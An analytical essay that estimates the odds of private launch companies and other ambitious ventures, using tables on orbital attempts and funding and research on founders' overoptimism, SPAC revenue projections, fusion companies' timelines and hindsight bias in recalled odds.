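Most private launch companies before SpaceX never got as far as a first flight to orbit. Seven are fairly well known.

The West German company OTRAG, which Lutz Kayser founded in 1975, planned to make rockets cheaply by bundling many simple, identical tubes. It flew small test versions in Zaire from 1977. The Soviet Union and other governments objected, fearing the work could lead to missiles, and Zaire told the company to leave in 1979. OTRAG moved to Libya, which alarmed those governments further, and closed in the 1980s without attempting an orbital launch.

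Space Services, in Houston, lost its first rocket in an engine test in 1981. The next year it sent the Conestoga I, built around a surplus missile motor, on a short flight into space and back. It never found enough customers for an orbital version, and EER Systems took over the project. EER's larger Conestoga broke up less than a minute after liftoff in 1995, and EER didn't build another.

The American Rocket Company, which started in 1985, developed engines that burn solid fuel with a liquid oxidiser. Its founder, George Koopman, died in a car accident in 1989. A few months later, a valve fault left the company's first test rocket burning on the pad. The company kept testing engines as its funding shrank, and closed in the mid-1990s.

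The next three companies were hoping for a boom in communications satellites. Rotary Rocket built a vehicle that was supposed to land using helicopter blades. Its test version made three short hops in 1999, and the company closed in 2001 after investors lost interest.

Beal Aerospace did not need outside investors because Andrew Beal, a Dallas banker, paid for it himself. It test-fired a very large engine in 2000, but Beal shut the company that October, complaining that NASA was about to subsidise his competitors. *The Six Million Dollar Man* (2003), a SpaceNews profile of Musk, gives a less flattering explanation, that Beal had spent millions on a heavy rocket when the market already had too many of them.

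Kistler Aerospace spent several hundred million dollars and built much of a reusable two-stage rocket. It filed for bankruptcy in 2003 after its expected satellite customers collapsed. A successor company won a NASA contract in 2006, but NASA cancelled it a year later because the company couldn't raise its share of the money. Musk told SpaceNews in 2003 that he had looked at Kistler and didn't think he had enough money "to push them over the top".

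Orbital Sciences was the success. It began in 1982 with a more modest product, a rocket stage for moving satellites to higher orbits after the Space Shuttle had released them. It then worked with a motor manufacturer to develop Pegasus, a small rocket dropped from an aircraft in flight. The first customer was a US defence research agency. Pegasus reached orbit on its first flight in 1990. The second flight fell short of its intended orbit, and three of the first 14 failed completely, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Pegasus kept flying, rarely in later years, until July 2026.

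One of the seven companies reached orbit, and only two tried. Space Capital (2018), an investment firm, described the first commercial rocket ventures as ill-fated "as often as not", which understates how often they failed. Adding four lesser-known American companies from the same period (Starstruck, E'Prime Aerospace, Kelly Space and Pioneer Rocketplane) lowers the success rate to one in 11. Hardly any of the companies failed because a rocket blew up on its way to orbit. Most ran out of money or customers first, so the failure rate of first flights is a poor guide to their chances.

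### The entrants since 2002

Carlos Niederstrasser, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, began counting small launch vehicles in 2015. In *Small Launch Vehicles*, Niederstrasser (2018) included any project that was developing a complete rocket and had appeared on a website, on social media or in a press release. SpaceNews reported that his total rose from 31 in 2015 to 166 in 2022, of which only 11 were operational. According to the abstract in New Space Economy's *Small Launch Vehicles Market Survey 2022*, another 47 were in development, and he knew too little to judge a further 47. At least three of the 11 operational rockets have since retired.

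Kulu's survey uses a slightly wider definition and lists 216 projects as of August 2025, including some by governments and large companies. Only 37, about one in six, had attempted an orbital launch. In 2023 the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson predicted that more than 100 small launch companies could go bankrupt within two years. The number of projects that Kulu lists as cancelled rose from 20 to 71 over that time, partly because he stopped giving the benefit of the doubt to companies that had been silent for years.

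The table lists the 19 private companies that have made a first attempt at orbit since 2002. It leaves out two Chinese companies, ExPace and CAS Space, that grew out of state bodies.

| Company | First attempt | Launches needed to reach orbit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 2006 | 4 | Launches more than anyone else |
| Rocket Lab | 2017 | 2 | Flying about twice a month |
| LandSpace (China) | 2018 | 3 | Flying; recovered a booster in August |
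| OneSpace (China) | 2019 | Not reached | Retired its rocket after one launch |
| iSpace (China) | 2019 | 1 | Flying |
| Virgin Orbit | 2020 | 2 | Bankrupt in 2023 |
| Astra | 2020 | 4 | Retired its rocket in 2022; successor not yet flown |
| Galactic Energy (China) | 2020 | 1 | Flying |
| Firefly | 2021 | 2 | Flying |
| ABL | 2023 | Not reached | Switched to missiles in 2024 |
| Relativity | 2023 | Not reached | Building a larger rocket |
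| Space Pioneer (China) | 2023 | 1 | Flying |
| Orienspace (China) | 2024 | 1 | Flying |
| Space One (Japan) | 2024 | Not reached | Still trying |
| Blue Origin | 2025 | 1 | Flying, despite an explosion |
| Isar Aerospace (Germany) | 2025 | 2 | Reached orbit in September |
| Gilmour Space (Australia) | 2025 | Not reached | Still trying |
| Innospace (South Korea) | 2025 | Not reached | Still trying |
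| Skyroot (India) | 2026 | 1 | Reached orbit in July |

Thirteen of the 19 companies (68%) have reached orbit, and 11 of those (58% of the total) are still flying. Rocket Lab scheduled its 100th mission for 14 November 2026 (Wall 2026, *Rocket Lab launching 100th space mission early on Nov. 14*). As far as outsiders can tell, only SpaceX has reported a profit for a full year.

Four of the six Chinese companies succeeded on their first attempt, compared with two of the 13 others. Several of the Chinese companies started with solid-fuel rockets, which are simpler than liquid-fuel ones, and hired experienced engineers from the state space programme. The two other companies that succeeded also had unusual advantages. Jeff Bezos had funded Blue Origin for two decades before its first attempt, and former engineers of India's space agency founded Skyroot.

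The 68% applies only to companies that got as far as a launch. Kulu's data allow some wider counts, but these exclude Blue Origin and Orienspace because their rockets are too big for the survey.

| Which companies to count | Number | Reached orbit | Still flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organisation that started between 2002 and 2024 | 189 | 11 (6%) | 9 (5%) |
| Those that raised more than $1 million | At least 64 | 11 (17%) | 9 (14%) |
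| Those that raised more than $50 million | About 34 | 11 (32%) | 9 (26%) |
| Those that attempted a launch | 17 | 11 (65%) | 9 (53%) |

The share that reached orbit ranges from 6% to 65%, depending on the group. The second row is probably the best reference class for a new company with some backing, because it excludes projects that never went beyond a website. Its 17% rate could rise, because many of these companies are still working on their first rocket. The third row has a higher rate, but investors give the largest sums to companies that already seem close to orbit, so a founder can't double the odds just by raising more.

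### Money for several failures

Thirteen of the 19 companies failed on their first launch. Seven of those later reached orbit, after two to four launches. OneSpace, ABL and Relativity abandoned their rockets after one attempt. A launch company therefore needs enough money to continue after at least one failure.

Isar's first rocket lost control in March 2025 and fell into the sea about 30 seconds after liftoff because a vent valve had opened by mistake. Its second reached orbit 17 months later and released five satellites, according to Space Daily's *Europe has launched satellites aboard its own rockets for decades* (2026). Isar had raised $655 million by mid-2025, according to one estimate in Kulu's survey.

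Nearly all the companies that have an operational rocket, or are close to one, have raised at least $100 million. Galactic Energy had raised about $73 million when it first launched, the lowest figure Kulu found for a private company. Falcon 1 cost about $90 million to develop, or roughly $150 million in today's money.

ABL raised about $461 million, but it lost one rocket in flight and another in a ground test, and then left the launch business. Relativity had raised more than $1.3 billion when it cancelled its first rocket after one launch. Both companies could in principle have afforded a second attempt, but Relativity decided that a larger rocket was a better use of the money, which may turn out to be right. Kulu estimates that investors and governments have put $7 billion to $8 billion into small launch since 2002 and that most companies will never earn back their share.

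Selection also somewhat biases the comparison between companies that tried again and companies that stopped. Rocket Lab's first flight came close to orbit, which made the second easier to fund than it would have been after an explosion on the pad.

### Governments as customers

Musk told SpaceNews in 2003 that access to the US government as a customer was the biggest advantage an American launch company had, and that Kistler's plan to launch from Australia gave it up. SpaceX's history supports this. NASA awarded the company a $278 million development agreement in August 2006, five months after the first Falcon 1 failed, and a $1.6 billion cargo contract in December 2008, three months after the fourth reached orbit. Orbital Sciences also had a government customer from the start.

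European governments have also funded their own launch companies. Kulu reports that Germany committed another €95 million to Isar and two rivals in 2024. The European Space Agency offers up to €169 million in support to each company in its competition for new launchers. Isar was the first of the competitors to reach orbit, according to ESA's *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026). In China, LandSpace received $123 million of state funding in 2024.

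A launch company's chances depend on what a few officials decide, which makes these companies harder to use as a reference class. Government support can also favour companies that are already flying. In Payload's *The State of Launch 2026* (2026), a Rocket Lab executive points out that some US defence programmes require bidders to demonstrate a capability by a deadline, and that bidders who can't find a launch in time drop out.

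### The size of the market

A launch company can solve all its engineering problems and still have too few customers. In 2003 Musk expected the market for Falcon 1 to reach about five launches a year. At $6 million each, those launches would have brought in $30 million a year, not much for a company that planned to spend $100 million on development. He saw the small rocket as a way to prove that SpaceX could build rockets before it raised money for something bigger.

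Many later founders treated small rockets as the business itself. Astra told investors in 2021 that it would launch 165 times in 2024. It didn't launch that year, and its owners took it private at a value of about $12 million, down from about $2.1 billion at its stock market debut. Rocket Lab made the most accurate forecast of the companies that Kulu compares, but its 2024 launch revenue was $125 million, below the $232 million it had predicted.

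Demand for small rockets fell short largely because SpaceX sells spare room on its big ones. SpaceX charges $6,500 per kilogram, with a minimum of $325,000, while a dedicated launch on Rocket Lab's small rocket costs about $37,500 per kilogram. The small rocket can deliver a satellite to the exact orbit its owner wants, but few owners will pay nearly six times as much for that. The share of small satellites that flew on small rockets fell from 6% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Smallsats by the Numbers 2026*.

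Unreliable rockets do not fully explain the company failures of this period. The Space Review's *Lagging demand for small launchers* recounts that Chris Kemp, Astra's chief executive, argued in early 2022 that launching quickly mattered more than reliability, shortly before one of Astra's rockets failed. Dan Hart, who ran Virgin Orbit, replied that customers wanted reliability above all. Virgin Orbit ended up with the better record, with four successes in six launches, but still went bankrupt.

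Rocket Lab shows that a small rocket can cover its costs. In the first half of 2025, it earned $7.5 million and spent $5.3 million per launch. Its launches had brought in more than they cost since about the second quarter of 2023, a year in which it launched ten times. Like most of its surviving competitors, Rocket Lab is now developing a larger rocket, called Neutron.

### SpaceX's chances as they looked in 2002

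The record up to 2002 supports two separate estimates of SpaceX's chance of reaching orbit. The simpler one counts companies. One of 11 had succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives the next company a 15% chance. Applying the likelihood ratio for a founder with an earlier success, as was done for Tesla, raises this to 26%.

The other estimate splits the problem into two stages, getting to a launch and then succeeding. Two of the seven well-known companies attempted an orbital launch, or 29%. Musk could pay for development himself, which had been the main obstacle for most of the others, so 50% might have been fairer. A newcomer's first flight succeeded three times in 11. If the company could afford three launches, each with the same chance, the probability of at least one success was

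1 − (8/11)³ = 62%

Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives 18% to 31%, close to the first estimate. A fourth launch would have raised the 62% to 72%, and SpaceX needed four launches to reach orbit.

Building a lasting business was harder than reaching orbit. SpaceX would have to reach orbit, find enough work for a small rocket, raise money for a larger one and get that to orbit too. Only Orbital Sciences had done anything similar, so a forecaster would have had to guess what share of the companies that reached orbit would manage the rest. A third to a half seems reasonable, which puts the overall chance at roughly 5% to 15%. This record provides no base rate for SpaceX's later success, because no private company before it had launched more than half the world's payload mass.

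### An entrant's chances now

A company that starts today and raises a few million dollars has roughly a one-in-six chance of reaching orbit. If it gets as far as a first flight, that flight has about a one-in-three chance of reaching orbit. The odds of building a launch business that pays for itself are much lower. Of at least 64 companies, only SpaceX has clearly succeeded, a rate of less than 2%. Counting Rocket Lab would raise the rate to 3%.

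Schedules are even less reliable. In 2023, companies had announced the first flights of 56 small rockets for 2023 to 2025, but only six of those debuts (11%) had happened by August 2025. When Kulu compiled his survey, the European companies MaiaSpace, Latitude and HyImpulse all planned a first launch in 2026, but by July 2026 they had moved it to 2027 (NewSpace Index, 2026). Experienced companies also face delays. Rocket Lab had hoped to launch Neutron in 2026, but Spaceflight Now's *Window for 2026 launch debut of Rocket Lab’s Neutron rocket ‘is narrowing’* (2026) reported in August that it might miss the year, and it had not flown by early December.

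One of the newest entrants is AST SpaceMobile, a satellite operator that announced its own rocket, Blacklift, in November 2026. It plans to launch its broadband satellites on Blacklift from 2028 (Wall, 2026, *AST SpaceMobile announces new 'Blacklift' rocket, targets 2028 launch debut*). If the small rockets are a fair guide, the chance of a first flight on schedule is about 10%. The company should have a better than one in six chance of eventually reaching orbit, because its own satellites give it the kind of customer that Astra and Virgin Orbit couldn't find.

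## Founders' expectations compared with results

New car makers and rocket companies have a poor record, but founders usually rate their own chances highly. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked nearly 3,000 new business owners in the United States to estimate their odds of success. Fewer than 2% said one in ten or lower, which is where Musk says he put SpaceX.

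Most of these owners ran ordinary small businesses such as shops, so their answers can't show whether Musk's figure was right. But there are enough ordinary founders for researchers to compare their expectations with results.

### What new owners said in 1985

In spring 1985, Cooper and colleagues surveyed members of the National Federation of Independent Business, an association of small American firms. They analysed answers from 2,994 people who had become owners in 1984 or 1985. The median owner had invested slightly more than $20,000 and worked at least 60 hours a week, so most had good reason to think about their chances.

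Owners estimated the odds of "your business succeeding" and then of "any business like yours" succeeding, each as a number of chances in ten.

| Chances in ten | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 or 6 | 14% | 39% |
| 7 to 9 | 48% | 28% |
| 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Average answer | 8.1 | 5.9 |

Among the owners, 81% gave themselves at least a seven-in-ten chance of success, and a third said they were certain to succeed. About a third of those who were certain also thought a similar business had no better than an even chance. Of all the owners, 68% rated their own chances as better than those of similar businesses, 27% as the same and 5% as worse.

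Earlier research had linked nine characteristics to success, including a college education, management experience and starting capital. Together they explained only 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves. Owners who had been to college rated their chances 0.19 points higher on the ten-point scale, and poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones. This is weaker evidence that owners misjudged their odds than it seems, because the earlier research was patchy and the nine characteristics may not have predicted success very well.

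Cooper and colleagues suspected that the owners had talked themselves into their optimism. People tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. Researchers have seen this in job seekers, voters and people betting on horses. But the owners could also have been hopeful as a group because optimistic people are more likely to start businesses, even if none of them changed their minds after starting.

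The survey's biggest weakness is that it did not define "success". Cooper and colleagues cite a count based on telephone directories, in which 34% of firms had disappeared after two years and 50% after five. If firms closed at a steady rate over the first two years, about 81% survived each year. Owners who took success to mean being open a year later were therefore almost exactly right on average. Owners who took it to mean lasting five years were too optimistic, because a one-year-old firm had about a 62% chance of doing so, close to the 5.9 out of 10 that owners gave similar businesses.

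The sample also left out some failures. The median owner had been in business for 12 months, and owners who had already closed their firms were unlikely to answer. About 30% had bought their firm rather than started it, so they may have had past sales to base their forecasts on.

Cooper and colleagues planned to follow the firms for two more years, but their 1988 article contains no outcomes, so we can't tell from it whether the owners were well calibrated. If half of the businesses had succeeded, and the odds their owners gave had been unrelated to which ones did, the owners' answers would have had a Brier score of 0.39, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

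### When most people can rate themselves above average

Of the founders surveyed, 68% rated their chances as better than those of similar businesses. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that such figures do not by themselves prove overconfidence, because a group of perfectly rational people can produce them.

Suppose that of 100 new businesses, half are strong and half are weak, and no owner knows at first which kind they have. In the first year, a serious crisis hits 10% of the strong businesses and 60% of the weak ones.

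| First year | Strong businesses | Weak businesses | Chance that the business is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Crisis | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The 65 owners who had no crisis should each conclude that their business is probably one of the strong ones. So 65% of owners rate themselves above average without any mistake in their reasoning, although only half of all owners are above average.

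The reverse happens when the task is hard. If crises hit 60% of the strong businesses and 90% of the weak ones, 75 owners will have a crisis, and each should think their business has only a 40% chance of being strong. Benoît and Dubra's argument also explains why most people rate themselves below average at difficult things. A group of rational rocket founders might do the same after their first launches, since 13 of the 19 companies that have tried since 2002 failed the first time.

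Rational beliefs can't be just anything, however, because across the whole group they have to average out to the truth. In the first example, 65 owners believe 69% and 35 believe 14%, which averages 50%, the true share of strong businesses. This sets a limit on how many people can hold a confident belief:

share of people who give odds of at least q ≤ true success rate ÷ q

If half of all businesses are above average, 68% of owners can rationally think theirs probably is, as long as they are on average no more than about 74% sure. Cooper and colleagues didn't ask owners how sure they were, so their 68% figure is not evidence of overconfidence.

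The averages in the same survey are better evidence. If the owners were rational and their businesses were typical, the average odds they gave themselves should have matched the average odds they gave similar businesses. Instead, the odds they gave themselves averaged 2.2 points higher. For the averages to match, the 5% who rated themselves worse than others would have had to rate themselves far worse, to balance the 68% who rated themselves better.

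Survival could explain only part of the gap between the odds owners gave their own business and the odds they gave "any business like yours". The second group includes businesses that closed in their first year, while the survey mostly reached ones that had not. If 19% closed in that year, a 59% success rate for all businesses would become 73% for those still open, which is still lower than the odds owners gave their own. If survival were the explanation, owners should also become more hopeful the longer they last, but those who had just started were as hopeful as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

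The survey therefore gives some evidence of overoptimism, though owners may have had a different kind of success in mind when they answered the second question. Two later experiments designed to address Benoît and Dubra's objection found overconfidence that a rational group who cared only about money could not have produced. For founders, the clearest test is to compare their expectations with what happened to them.

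### Studies that followed the founders

Gavin Cassar compared founders' expectations with their results using the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics, which interviewed Americans while they were still setting up a business and then followed them. The panel also has data on how founders later recalled their odds. Cassar found that founders overestimated the chance that their efforts would lead to an operating business. Those who did get one overestimated its sales and number of employees. Founders who had prepared financial projections were even more overoptimistic about sales, as one would expect if detailed plans strengthen the inside view.

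*Why are all new entrepreneurs better than average?* (2005) covers Finnish start-ups that were four months old. Of the founders, 87% expected to survive for at least three years, while the survival rate was around 60%. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the gap, such as the wording of the question, careless answers and trouble with probabilities. When prompted to think again, a third of the founders changed their estimates.

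The gap between 87% and 60% suggests overoptimism but may overstate it. If every founder had a 60% chance and knew it, all could truthfully say they expected to survive. By the limit above, 87% of a rational group could expect to survive as long as those 87% were on average no more than 69% sure. A fair test needs the odds each founder gave themselves, not just the number who expected to survive.

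*Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2014) compared founders' survival forecasts with outcomes, using data on start-ups in Finland and people setting up businesses in the United States. Founders in both countries were too optimistic on average. The odds they gave also barely distinguished the ventures that survived from those that closed, so the forecasts had poor resolution as well as poor calibration.

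These two faults need different remedies, as an invented group with a 60% survival rate shows.

| What founders say | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Everyone says 87% | 0.31 |
| Everyone says 60% | 0.24 |
| Half say 80% and half say 40%, and both groups are right | 0.20 |

Telling founders the base rate could move them from the first row to the second. Hyytinen and colleagues point out that it would do little to move them to the third, because the same base rate applies to everyone. To improve resolution, founders would have to know something about their own venture that sets it apart, and most apparently didn't.

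About a quarter of the founders gave no estimate for a typical venture. Those who did were less overoptimistic about their own, which fits Kahneman's advice to look at similar cases first. But founders who can give such an estimate may already be better informed, so asking the others for one might not make them more realistic.

*Entrepreneurial optimism and survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2012), an earlier version of the research, found a small group of founders whose estimates of their odds were unbiased. In both countries, founders with more education and more experience in their industry were less optimistic.

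### Expectations about growth

Founders seem better at predicting how fast their business will grow than whether it will last. The best evidence comes from France, where the national statistics office surveys about a quarter of new founders every four years. It asks whether they expect the business to develop, stay as it is or struggle, and researchers can compare the answers with tax records.

Augustin Landier and David Thesmar compared them for firms that people started or took over in 1994 and 1998. They counted a firm as having developed if its sales grew by more than 3%. Just over half of the founders had predicted correctly. Landier and Thesmar then looked at which founders tended to expect more than they achieved:

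- **People with a new idea of their own** were more overoptimistic than others.
- **People who started a firm** were more overoptimistic than those who took one over. This was the largest difference.
- **People who had started a business before** were also more overoptimistic, so experience of founding a company didn't seem to cure the problem.
- **People who knew the industry** were more realistic.

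The first two results suggest that optimism grows with novelty, which matters for unprecedented ventures. But the effects were modest, and a new idea accounted for only about a tenth of the typical spread in founders' errors. Education raised optimism in the French data but lowered it in Finland and the United States, so it is hard to generalize about its effect.

Overoptimistic founders in France also relied more on short-term loans, which a bank can refuse to renew if the business does badly. Founders who don't expect to do badly have little reason to avoid such loans, so this suggests that many believed the expectations they reported in the survey. The direct relationship was weak, though, and the stronger estimate assumes that errors founders made three years later were unrelated to how they had first borrowed.

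*Learning from Errors in Entrepreneurship* (Hebert, 2021) compares expectations with results for more than 200,000 French founders who started firms between 1998 and 2014. Only 21% were too optimistic, while 36% were too pessimistic. A founder who expected a quiet year and had a good one was counted as too pessimistic. These founders were forecasting the near future of firms that already existed, so the results are not directly comparable with the 1985 American survey, which they seem to contradict.

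Founders with bolder plans were much less likely to achieve them. Only 39% of founders planned to develop their business, and 24% planned to hire. About 21% of all founders overestimated their development and about 21% overestimated their hiring, so roughly half of those who planned to develop and most of those who planned to hire fell short.

Hebert also found that founders learned. Those who had overestimated their prospects tended to lower their expectations, and individual founders became less likely to make errors over time. Founders who corrected their errors had about 8% more sales over the next three years. Correcting errors may have helped the business, or better managers may both learn faster and sell more. Founders of unprecedented ventures have less chance to learn this way because they may wait years for the first result.

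*Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (Dinlersoz and Ma, 2026) linked 17 million US business applications to their outcomes. Applicants overestimated how many people they would employ in their first year, mainly because many expected to become employers and never did. Those who did become employers usually underestimated how many people they would hire.

Suppose 100 applicants each expect to employ five people, but only 30 go ahead, and those 30 employ seven each. The average across all applicants is 2.1, less than half of what they expected, but someone who surveyed only the 30 employers would call them pessimists. This selection effect probably explains part of the pessimism in France, where the survey covered only people who had already started.

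Cassar found that founders who got a business operating still overestimated how many employees it would have, which conflicts with Dinlersoz and Ma's result. The newer data cover far more people. Together, the studies suggest that founders are too hopeful mainly about whether the business will start and last. The studies agree less on whether founders also overestimate how large a lasting business will be.

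Much of the error in founders' forecasts is noise rather than optimism. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) paid more than 6,000 American firms for accurate sales forecasts over five years. The firms, especially the smaller ones, still forecast badly, were too sure of their estimates and showed a consistent bias. In another group of entrepreneurs, only 13% of short-run sales forecasts came within 10% of actual sales, while repeating the previous three months' sales would have come that close 15% of the time. The tendency to forecast too high accounted for only 7.5% of the average squared error. The rest was noise, with some forecasts far too high and others far too low.

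If founders of unprecedented ventures are equally noisy, subtracting a standard amount for optimism won't do much to improve any one founder's estimate.

### Forecasts for investors

Unlike founders answering a survey, founders selling shares gain by exaggerating. The best record of forecasts made for investors comes from companies that went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a listed company that has cash but no business of its own. Its organisers, called sponsors, usually have 18 to 24 months to find a private company to merge with, and must return the money to investors if they fail.

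Sponsors typically receive a fifth of the SPAC's shares, which are valuable only if a merger goes through. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) cites an estimate that sponsors gained $51 million on average and could profit even if the share price fell after the merger. So neither the sponsor nor the founder had much reason to question a company's optimistic forecast.

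Companies that go public through an ordinary IPO in the United States rarely publish forecasts, partly because investors can sue over them. Lawyers thought that a SPAC merger offered some protection from such lawsuits, until the US markets regulator removed it in 2024. Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues' *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* found that 80% of the companies in such mergers published projections, which extended nearly four years ahead on average.

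Only 35% of the companies with observable results met their revenue projections. That is below the roughly 50% expected if the projections were fair median estimates, but not absurdly low. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the later projections had not yet come due and companies met longer-range projections less often.

On average, SPAC companies expected revenue to grow by 116% a year. Firms that had recently gone public in the ordinary way achieved 41%, and a matched group of listed firms achieved 36%. At 116% a year, a company's revenue would be about 22 times as large after four years, compared with four times at 41%. Only about 3% of ordinary newly listed firms did better than the average five-year SPAC projection.

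Dambra and colleagues give a lower average for a sample of 373 companies, 67.7% a year. They used the compound rate over the whole forecast, which a single huge year affects less. If revenue goes from $10 million to $40 million and then to $48 million, the average of the two yearly rates is 160%, but the compound rate is 119%. Many companies also forecast much slower growth than the average, and the median was 39%.

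Companies that forecast faster growth got a slightly better share-price reaction when they announced the merger, and small investors bought more of their shares. Over the following year, their shares did worse than those of similar companies, and shareholders were more likely to sue them. Dambra and colleagues caution that companies with bold forecasts may differ in other ways, so the forecast may not have caused the poor results.

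Most of the companies also stopped forecasting once they had the money. Only 38% gave any forecast in the year after the merger, and those forecasts extended about seven months ahead on average. If founders had published the long forecasts because they found them useful, more of them would probably have continued.

Seven of the twelve electric-vehicle companies listed earlier went public through SPACs: Lucid, Faraday Future, Nikola, Arrival, Fisker Inc., Canoo and Lordstown. Five of the seven had failed by early 2025. Lucid, one of the two that survived, told investors in 2021 that it would deliver 20,000 cars in 2022 and 90,000 in 2024. It delivered about 4,400 in 2022 (22% of the forecast) and 10,200 in 2024 (11%). Lordstown expected to sell about 32,000 pickups in 2022 and sold only a handful. Arrival forecast revenue of about $14 billion for 2024 but never sold a vehicle.

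Astra's forecast of 165 launches in 2024 also came from a SPAC merger. These projections have exact numbers and dates, so they are much easier to check than the odds in the 1985 survey. But they were sales material, so we can't learn from them what the founders believed.

### When fusion companies expect to deliver power

Car makers and launch companies had at least some precedent, but nobody has yet supplied a power grid with electricity from nuclear fusion. Dozens of companies have still said when they expect it to happen. Their trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, has surveyed them every year since 2021.

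In the 2026 survey, 71% of respondents expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The table compares this with two earlier surveys, using Physics World's report on the first and Jones's *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (2025) for the 2025 survey.

| Survey | Companies | When they expected fusion power |
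|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 or 35 | More than two-thirds said the 2030s; 20% said the 2040s or 2050s |
| 2025 | 53 | More than half said the early 2030s; more than three-quarters said by the end of the decade |
| 2026 | 56 | 71% said by the 2030s |

Physics World gives 35 companies for 2021, but the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) gives 23.

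The companies' dates have hardly moved in five years. That is better than usual for large technical projects, where the finishing date keeps slipping. The end of the 2030s was 18 years away in 2021 and 13 years away in 2026.

Physics World describes the companies as having become more confident since 2021, and the association's chief executive, Holland (2023), also reported growing optimism about timescales in a presentation, *The Global Fusion Industry in 2023*. The numbers don't clearly support this. In 2021, 20% of companies gave a date after the 2030s, so as many as 80% may have expected fusion power by the end of the 2030s. If so, the share had fallen to 71% by 2026. The 2026 figure is also lower than the one for 2025.

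These shares are hard to compare because the group of companies surveyed changed. Even if the first survey covered 35 companies, at least 21 of the 56 in the 2026 survey were not in it. In the year before the 2026 survey, six companies joined and three withdrew. New companies probably tend to be hopeful, and those that lose hope may leave, so the overall share could stay steady even if every company kept postponing its own date. Ruling this out would require following each company's answers from year to year.

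The companies may also have been forecasting a different event in 2026 than in 2025. In Jones's account of the 2025 survey, they gave dates for delivering power themselves. In 2026 they gave a date for the first fusion plant, whoever builds it, which is much easier to get right. About 40 companies expect fusion power by the 2030s. If they meet their dates as often as the small-rocket companies, which met 11% of theirs, only about four will deliver on time. But if one does, all 40 will have been right about the first plant.

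The rocket figure is probably generous for fusion companies, because many organisations had reached orbit before those rocket companies started. A fusion company also has to solve several problems in a row, including finding materials that can withstand the reactor. But fusion companies have raised far more money than most rocket companies did, including about $4.5 billion in the year to July 2026.

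Fusion companies have a reason to give early dates because they are asking governments and investors for money. Their survey answers may therefore be closer to the SPAC projections than to the private expectations of French shopkeepers. A company risks little by giving a survey an early date that turns out to be wrong, though a few have made firmer commitments.

In 2023, Helion Energy agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first fusion plant, which it expected to have running by 2028, according to the association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025). This forecast specifies a company, a customer and a date, and its deadline is much earlier than most of the others. If Helion succeeds, most of the companies surveyed in 2026 will have been right about the first plant, but a missed deadline would be little evidence about whether another company can deliver in the 2030s.

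## Odds recalled after the outcome is known

Anyone can check Helion's 2028 date because the company announced it in advance. But the best-known odds that founders gave their own ventures mostly became public after those companies were famous. These odds are recalled estimates, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people remember their own forecasts badly.

### How hindsight bias works

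The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. Fischhoff told one group nothing more and told each of the other groups that a different ending had really happened. Everyone then judged how likely each ending had been, based only on the account. People who had been told an ending was true rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even though most of these endings were false. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the ending did not remove the effect.

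That experiment tested judgment, while another 1975 study, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, tested memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had for events they believed had happened, and lower odds for events they believed had not.

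Later researchers have proposed several explanations, including memory updating. People rarely store their original estimate, so they work it out again from what they know, and by then they know more. A founder who has learned that customers won't pay will find it hard to reconstruct an estimate made when that was still in doubt.

Another is sense-making. After a surprising outcome, people look for causes and best remember the facts that seem to have led to it, until the outcome looks inevitable. If they find no good cause, the bias can disappear or reverse, and they say they would never have guessed.

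The third is self-image. People like to think they saw things coming, and someone whose venture failed may feel better believing it never had much of a chance.

| Explanation | Recalled odds after a failure | Recalled odds after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Memory updating | Too low | Too high |
| Sense-making | Too low, if the failure makes sense | Too high, or too low if the success is still baffling |
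| Self-image | Too low, which softens the loss | Too high to look wise, or too low to look skilled |

All three explanations predict that founders who fail will recall odds that are too low. They differ about founders who succeed, so a study of failures alone can show that recollections are biased but not why.

### Founders who gave up

Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, compared the odds founders gave while setting up a business with the odds they remembered after quitting. The data came from the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics, which found founders by telephoning about 60,000 Americans at random. Cassar and Craig kept 705 people who were starting a business for themselves and had not yet had more than three months of positive cash flow. Later interviews established the outcome of 542 of the businesses. In 208 of these, the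 founder had quit and nobody else had got the business running. Of those 208 founders, 198 had answered both questions about their odds.

Of the 198, 92% had put in their own money, 73% had bought materials or stock, and 41% had worked on the business full-time at some point.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Odds given in the first interview | 77.3% | 80% |
| Odds recalled after quitting | 58.8% | 50% |
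| Fall | 18.5 points | 20 points |
| Size of the error in either direction | 30.4 points | 25 points |

The average fall is consistent with hindsight bias, but the recollections were also very noisy. At least a quarter of the founders recalled odds equal to or higher than those they had given.

The correlation between founders' original and recalled odds was only 0.15, where 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. A founder who had first said 100% would on average recall about 62%, and one who had first said 50% would recall about 55%, so the recalled odds barely showed who had been certain of success.

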